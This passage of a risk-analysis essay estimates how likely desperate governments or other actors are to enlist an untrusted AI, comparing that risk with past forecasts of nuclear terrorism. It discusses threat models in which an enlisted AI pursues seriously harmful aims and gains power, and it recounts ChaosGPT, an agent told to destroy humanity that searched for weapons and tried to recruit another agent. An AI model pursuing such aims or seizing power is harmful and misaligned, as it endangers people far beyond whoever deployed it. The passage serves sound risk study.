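A ruler who enlists an AI may not have made this mistake. He may correctly see that the AI is dangerous for his country and still prefer it to certain death. The action's value to him also depends on his situation, since a secure ruler would be worse off taking the same gamble. In the curse, the members are trying to serve the same common good, and the action has the same value whoever takes it.

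This affects which remedies could work. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their information, hold a vote or follow an existing institution's rules. Members can also be more cautious without talking to one another, by remembering that their own choice matters only if everyone else has decided against acting. In one of the paper's examples, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if they estimate it to be above 1.

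All these remedies rely on people who want the best result for everyone. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause some genetic research until they had discussed its safety, and they had time to wait for that discussion. A dictator with rebels outside his capital doesn't have time to wait, and learning that 12 other governments refused an AI's help doesn't improve his position.

The curse does apply to actors who don't realise that they are gambling. If 13 governments judge the same AI system, the one that most overestimates the system's reliability is the most likely to give it command of an army. Independent test results could correct that error, but they would have little effect on a ruler who already knows the odds.

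Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support making people conform, since mavericks who ignored the majority have produced much progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this admission to argue against them. The objection is weaker for actors facing ruin, because a ruler gambling for resurrection expects others to bear the losses, whereas a maverick scientist usually hopes others will benefit from the risk.

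### Longer periods

Small risks add up over time. If the chance of an enlistment were a constant 10% per decade, the chance of at least one in five decades would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. In Sotos's paper on civilisations, ten actors exposed for one year add as much risk as one actor exposed for ten. The paper also includes a shortcut: the number of years until the chance of at least one case reaches 50% is about 0.7 divided by the average number of cases per year. If thirteen actors are exposed per decade and each has a 7.5% chance of enlisting an untrusted AI, there are about 0.1 cases per year, so the chance reaches 50% roughly seven years after a capable AI arrives.

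A constant rate is a poor assumption over several decades because the first enlistment may change everyone's behaviour. A public disaster could lead governments to guard powerful models more closely, and a successful rescue could make AI look like an ordinary way to survive a coup. These changes would affect the chance of later enlistments, but not the chance of a first.

The period of danger may also end. Researchers could learn to test AI systems so well that the available ones are no longer untrusted, or an AI could become so capable that it no longer needs desperate allies. If the risk is 10% per decade and the danger never ends, the chance that an enlistment ever happens approaches 100%. If there is a 30% chance after each decade that the danger has ended for good, that chance falls to 27%.

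The danger could also stop and start again. Sotos makes this point about biological attacks, where a defence against one microbe does not rule out an attack with another. New AI models may renew the danger in the same way, since each one is untrusted until somebody has tested it, and a desperate government may not wait for the tests.

Shared uncertainty also affects the risk over several decades. Suppose the true risk per decade is equally likely to be zero or 20%. The risk for the first decade is 10%, as before, but the risk over five decades is 34%, instead of the 41% that a constant 10% per decade would give. Each decade without such a case would also be some evidence for the lower value.

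### From enlistment to catastrophe

An enlistment need not end in catastrophe. The AI may do as it is told, fail harmlessly, or behave so badly that soldiers disconnect it within hours. Let c be the chance that one enlistment leads to a catastrophe, meaning very great harm far beyond the actor that made the bargain. The chance that a given actor both enlists an AI and causes a catastrophe is then p × c, and

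chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − pc)^N

If c is 5%, the chance of catastrophe with 100 actors and a p of 1% is about 5%, not 63%. It is also about 5% with the middle values of 13 actors and a p of 7.5%.

The 5% value for c is only an illustration, because there are no cases to estimate it from. It would be right if, for example, one in four enlisted AIs pursued seriously harmful aims, half of those gained enough power to do great damage, and outsiders failed to stop 40% of those. If one of these steps is much less likely, c is proportionally lower.

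The formula treats every enlisted AI as a separate danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models competition between AI developers, compares this assumption with another, that only the winner can cause a disaster. The choice of assumption makes little difference when enlistments are rare. At the middle values, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 5% to 3% if only one enlisted AI per decade can become dangerous. With 50 actors who each have a 30% chance of enlisting an AI, it falls from 53% to 5%.

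Enlisted systems may also share flaws, since desperate actors would probably download the same few models. If ten actors enlist systems with independent flaws and c is 5%, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is about 40%. If all ten use the same model, and either every copy fails or none does, the chance is 5%, but a failure would happen in ten places at once.

The size of the damage therefore has to be estimated separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the probability of a catastrophe and the expected loss (the average damage, including cases with none) are not interchangeable. A one-in-20 chance of a million deaths has the same expected loss as a one-in-2,000 chance of 100 million, but is a hundred times as likely.

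### Which number matters most

Changing p has a proportionally smaller effect on the total when Np is large. When Np is 3, halving p lowers the total from 95% to 78%. When Np is 0.3, halving p cuts the total nearly in half, from 26% to 14%. A large mistake about p therefore matters less for someone who thinks enlistment is almost certain than for someone who thinks it is unlikely.

The middle estimate lies between these cases, with an Np of about 1 and a total probability of 64%. Halving p lowers the total to 39%, and halving N lowers it to 40%. Equal proportional errors in N and p therefore have almost the same effect, so the less certain of the two matters more. In the table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values. The probability p is the product of g, the chance that an actor takes a drastic risk, and a, the chance that the risk includes an untrusted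 AI.

| Input and its range | N | p | Aggregate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, 10% to 60% | 13 | 3% to 18% | 33% to 92% |
| g, 10% to 50% | 13 | 2.5% to 12.5% | 28% to 82% |
| Governments facing ruin, 10 to 100 | 7.5 to 30.5 | 7.5% | 44% to 91% |
| Share of those governments with enough time, 20% to 70% | 8.7 to 18.3 | 7.5% | 49% to 76% |

The input with the largest range is a, for which there is no historical evidence. Better data on coups could narrow the estimate of how many governments are endangered but would leave most of the uncertainty in place. It would probably be more useful to study how officials under pressure delegate decisions to AI, perhaps in war games, even though the players would not really be afraid of dying.

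### The results

The low, middle and high values of N are 3, 13 and 50 actors per decade, and those of p are 1%, 7.5% and 30%. In each cell below, the first figure assumes that the actors decide independently and that a capable AI is available for the whole decade. The figure in brackets allows for the shared cause, using the earlier estimates of a 50% chance that a capable AI is available from the start of 2027, a 40% chance that one is available from 2031 and a 10% chance that none is.

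| | p = 1% | p = 7.5% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 3 | 3% (2%) | 21% (16%) | 66% (52%) |
| N = 13 | 12% (9%) | 64% (50%) | 99% (87%) |
| N = 50 | 39% (30%) | 98% (85%) | nearly 100% (90%) |

The corners of the table are unlikely because each needs both N and p to be at an extreme. One way to allow for this is to give the low and high values of N and p a weight of one quarter each and the middle values a weight of one half. The weighted average of the table is then 58% without the shared cause and 48% with it. Putting the average N of about 20 and the average p of 11.5% straight into the formula would give 91%, so ignoring shared uncertainty can make the estimate much too high.

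These totals use the same p for firms as for governments, which is probably too high for firms. If p were 2% for firms, the middle total would fall from 64% to 54%, or from 50% to 42% with the shared cause.

The figures close to 100% deserve the least trust. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is right only if the argument behind it is sound. The paper is about very small risks, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the world, but the same is true of near-certainties. If 50 actors each have an independent 30% chance of enlisting an untrusted AI, the chance that none of them does is about one in 50 million. A serious error in the definitions, the counts or the assumption of independence is far more likely than that.

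## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

Researchers have used the same arithmetic before to forecast whether one of several actors would commit a terrible act. The best-documented case is nuclear terrorism, in which a non-government group explodes a nuclear bomb. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several prominent experts thought such an attack was more likely than not within a decade. Their forecasts can now be compared with twenty years of events.

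### Bunn's model

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, divided the risk into a few steps and put a number on each. He began with the groups that might attack rather than the amount of nuclear material in the world. He reasoned that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with enough for ten, because thieves need only enough for one.

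In his worked example, two terrorist groups want a nuclear weapon and are capable enough to have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six per decade. An attempt can follow any of four routes.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
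| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Transfer from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | – | 20% |

A group that succeeds has a 40% chance of turning what it acquired into a working bomb and, if it does, a 70% chance of delivering and exploding it. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6% chance of ending in an attack (20% × 40% × 70%). With six attempts in ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.944⁶, or 29%. The earlier calculation for AI has the same form, but uses the number of actors instead of the number of attempts.

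Bunn calls these values one plausible set and invites readers to try their own. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which suggests a 10% to 20% yearly chance of an attempt by each of two groups. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Without that allowance, the model gives between 11% and 21% per decade. Keeping the 30% but halving the chances of acquiring the material and of building the bomb gives 8%.

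The last route in the table, in which a government gives terrorists a bomb, involves the same desperation as enlisting an untrusted AI. Bunn gives this route only a 5% chance of success because the government would lose control of the bomb and could expect overwhelming retaliation. But he warns that a desperate government might see giving terrorists a bomb as its last chance to survive. If desperation raised the chance of success on this route to 50%, the total probability for the decade would rise from 29% to 40%.

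### What the experts expected

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the views of 85 of the 132 security specialists to whom Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent the survey. In one question, he asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" in the next ten years. The average answer was 29.2%, which Bunn says matched his own result by chance.

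The median was only 20%. Four of the 79 respondents were certain an attack would happen, and without them the average would have been about 25%. The question also covered attacks by governments, although 79% of the specialists thought terrorists were more likely to attack.

For the same ten years, the average forecasts were 33% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 31% for a major chemical one and 40% for a "dirty bomb" that spread radioactive material over a large part of a city. Lugar warned against combining the answers by formula, because the risks are not independent, but he suggested that the chance of at least one of the four kinds of attack might be as high as 70%. Treating the four median answers as independent gives 67%.

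By 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no major biological attack and no dirty bomb. The chemical forecast is harder to judge, because insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007 but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths.

The specialists' clearest mistake was about governments. Of the 77 who answered, 69 expected at least two more countries to get nuclear weapons within ten years, and the average forecast was four. Only North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, could count as a new nuclear state, so all 69 forecasts were too high. This is easy to check because they predicted a number of countries, whereas a single probability is hard to prove wrong.

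The figures also changed as people repeated them. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, collected later uses of the survey. One paper presented the 29% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. In one headline, the 70% chance of any of four kinds of attack became a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. A columnist at the *Wall Street Journal* argued that experts tend to overstate such risks because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. People who study the dangers of AI have the same incentive.

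### Ten obstacles or twenty

Other analysts got very different results by listing what terrorists would have to do. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), the political scientist John Mueller counted 20 obstacles, including obtaining highly enriched uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping a long project secret. A group with an even chance of getting past each one would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting past them all.

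In his book *On Nuclear Terrorism*, Michael Levi made a calculation more favourable to the terrorists. If a group faced only ten obstacles and had an 80% chance of overcoming each, it would succeed about one time in ten. Potter (2008), in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, praised the book for neither hyping the threat nor dismissing it.

| | 50% chance at each obstacle | 80% chance at each obstacle |
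|---|---|---|
| 10 obstacles | 1 in 1,000 | 11% |
| 20 obstacles | 1 in a million | 1.2% |

Combined with Bunn's six attempts per decade, Levi's numbers give a 49% chance of an attack and Mueller's give 0.0006%. Neither had seen a terrorist group try most of these steps, so the difference comes mainly from how each man divided the task into steps and what odds he thought reasonable for each.

Splitting one obstacle into two shouldn't change the overall estimate, so an analyst who does this should raise the odds of getting past each. To reach Bunn's 5.6% with 20 obstacles, a group needs an 87% chance at each one. But 50% sounds fair, even generous, for any single obstacle, so a longer list easily produces a lower overall estimate.

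Multiplying the odds also assumes that the obstacles are independent, but a group that can steal uranium is probably also better than most at keeping secrets. Suppose one group in ten is very capable and has a 90% chance of getting past each of 20 obstacles, while the others have a 50% chance. A group picked at random has a 1.2% chance of getting past all 20. Using the average chance at each obstacle, 54%, would give only about four in a million. Groups can also retry a failed step or find a way around it. On the other hand, a short list of obstacles may leave out steps that would stop nearly everyone.

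The estimate for AI has the same weakness. In it, p is the product of two chances: 30% that a leader takes a drastic risk, and 25% that the risk includes an untrusted AI. A sceptic could divide the second into five conditions. The leader must think of using an AI, believe that it would help, prefer it to other remedies, win over his subordinates and let it act without approval. If each condition had a 50% chance, the 25% would fall to 3%, p would fall from 7.5% to 0.9%, and the chance that at least one of 13 independent actors enlists an untrusted AI would fall from 64% to 12%. A leader who believes an AI would save him is also likely to prefer it, so the conditions overlap and 12% is probably too low, though the 25% is also a guess.

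Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism run from one in three billion to more than one in two. (This is Robert Downes, not the Downes who studied attacks on civilians.) Neither end of that range seems to be a yearly figure. The high one comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who forecast in 2004 that an attack was more likely than not within a decade, which is about 7% a year (Allison 2018, *Nuclear Terrorism*). The low one is Mueller's, and it looks like the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because a one-in-three chance of overcoming each of 20 obstacles gives one in 3.5 billion.

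The physicist Richard Garwin gave a higher figure that was in fact yearly, telling Congress in 2007 that American and European cities faced perhaps a 20% chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in the next year. Even after these corrections, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of roughly a billion.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning there is so little relevant data that any probability is misleading. They also object to models that treat terrorists' choices as fixed inputs, because terrorists adapt and because a group's chance of choosing a particular route is part of what the model should explain. When metal detectors made hijacking harder, for example, terrorists turned to other attacks, such as taking hostages. The same objection applies to p. Downes and Hobbs still think such models help people organise their thinking and find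 where they disagree.

### Two decades without an attack

Even where data are missing, some forecasts can be judged by what happened in the years since. In the Lugar survey, the median forecast for a nuclear attack within five years was 10%, which implies a 90% chance of no attack. The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) therefore set too strict a test when it suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year forecasts to be valid.

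The table shows each forecast's implied chance of two decades without an attack, assuming the danger stayed constant. One forecast is from Jeffrey Lewis, who founded the same blog and responded to Garwin there in *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). Lewis pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% in ten years, and preferred a figure about a tenth as large. The last column first gives the five forecasts equal weight, then multiplies each weight by that forecast's chance of two decades without an attack, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

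| Forecast | Chance of an attack per decade | Chance of none in two decades | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | close to 0 | close to 100% | 41% |
| Lewis | 18% | 67% | 28% |
| Bunn | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| Allison | 51% | 24% | 10% |
| Garwin | 89% | 1% | under 1% |

The two quiet decades are strong evidence against Garwin's estimate but very weak evidence against Bunn's. They favour Mueller's estimate over Bunn's by only two to one, so someone who initially found Bunn's three times as believable as Mueller's should still find it more believable. They don't help distinguish a chance of one in a hundred per decade from one in a million, since either makes two quiet decades almost certain.

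Allison bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. He said the result proved very little, like one toss of a slightly weighted coin. In 2018 he put the odds at 51% or higher for the decade to the end of 2024, and again no attack happened. A 51% forecast fails twice in a row about a quarter of the time, so these two misses don't refute him. But people who gave lower odds predicted both decades better, and it would be unreasonable to believe him as much now as in 2004.

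The danger may also have changed. Allison lists many reasons to think the world reduced the risk rather than just being lucky. The United States and its allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, more than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable material, and more than 50 civilian research reactors closed or switched to safer fuel. He thinks other changes, such as North Korea's growing arsenal, made matters worse. In one of Bunn's examples, better security lowers the risk per decade from 29% to 14%. At 14%, the chance of two decades without an attack is 74%.

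If warnings such as Bunn's helped improve security, they deserve some credit for the absence of an attack. But any failed forecaster can claim that the warning worked, so it helps to check the model's earlier steps too. Bunn's example implies six or seven serious attempts to get a nuclear weapon or material between 2006 and 2017. Yet Bunn and Roth (2017), reviewing the danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, named only al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as having seriously tried, and both groups' known efforts began before 2006. They saw only hints of interest from Islamic State, and called a terrorist nuclear explosion a low-probability event. Some attempts may have stayed secret, but attempts were probably rarer than in the example, either from the start or because fewer capable groups remained.

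### When somebody did act

In other cases, one person did what nearly everyone else refused to do. In April 2023 an anonymous user created ChaosGPT, an AI agent with five goals, the first of which was to destroy humanity. The user built it with Auto-GPT, a free program, then about a week old, that let OpenAI's models plan and carry out tasks by themselves. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent and posted on Twitter about the largest Soviet bomb, but it harmed nobody.

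He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to attempt such births until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Thousands of laboratories had the editing tool, CRISPR, and fertility clinics already knew how to handle embryos. If 2,000 teams could have done the same and each had an independent one-in-2,000 chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try was 63%.

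Both cases are famous because somebody acted, so they are weak evidence of how often such predictions come true. For comparison, after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected someone to clone a human soon. A company claimed in 2002 that it had, but never produced evidence, and there is still no confirmed case. Some people were willing to try, but cloning was much harder than editing an embryo. Scientists didn't clone a monkey by the same method until about 20 years after Dolly.

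Aum Shinrikyo gives a better comparison because the same people tried several weapons. The cult looked for uranium in Australia but never came close to building a bomb. It sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless strain. But it made the nerve gas sarin and killed more than 20 people with it in 1994 and 1995. Its members were willing to kill on a large scale throughout, so the results depended on how hard each weapon was to make and use.

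The prediction that someone will eventually act is usually right when the act takes little money or effort and many people could do it, because only a very small share of them need to be willing. When success takes many difficult steps, even determined people usually fail, so the prediction is unreliable.

### An easy act for a few actors

In Bunn's example, a terrorist group that makes a serious attempt at nuclear terrorism still has a 94% chance of failing. Enlisting an untrusted AI is easier. The 13 exposed actors already have the access, time and means, so a government among them could do it just by connecting an AI to drones and letting it act. A model is also easier to get than uranium because it can be copied.

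But 13 actors are far fewer than the people who could have made ChaosGPT or edited an embryo. If each actor has a one in 2,000 chance of being willing, the event is more likely than not with 2,000 actors but has only a 0.6% chance with 13. Patel's doubt that any government would be so stupid therefore matters much more here than a similar doubt about scientists would have mattered in 2018.

ChaosGPT also doesn't show that leaders will be willing to enlist an untrusted AI. Its creator risked almost nothing and may have meant it as a joke, while a ruler who lets an AI command his artillery could lose the army he still has. He Jiankui is a slightly better comparison, because he seems to have expected praise and misjudged the danger to himself. A government that thinks of an AI as ordinary software could misjudge the danger in a similar way.

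A catastrophe would still require several hard steps after the enlistment. The illustrative 5% chance that an enlistment leads to catastrophe came from three such steps. Someone who listed ten steps and gave each even odds would get 0.1%. With the middle values for N and p, that would lower the chance of a catastrophe over the decade from about 5% to 0.1%. So even if everyone agreed on how likely an enlistment was, a disagreement like Bunn's and Mueller's could arise over what happens after an AI gains power.

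Falling costs could make enlistment more like the cases in which somebody acted, but cheaper hardware alone would change little. If powerful models ran on ordinary computers, the earlier high estimates of access would apply. N would then rise from 13 to about 15, and the total for independent actors, with a capable AI available all decade, would rise from 64% to 69%. Faster installation would raise both figures more. If an actor also needed only a week instead of a month to put an AI to use, N would be about 23 and the total 84%.

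The count leaves out most defeated rebel groups, as well as drug cartels and criminal gangs. A larger change would come if a cheap model could do serious harm with a few drones or a modest bank account, because hundreds of these groups might then qualify. If 200 did, and each had a 1% chance of enlisting an untrusted AI, there would be an 87% chance of at least one enlistment, even if every government refused.
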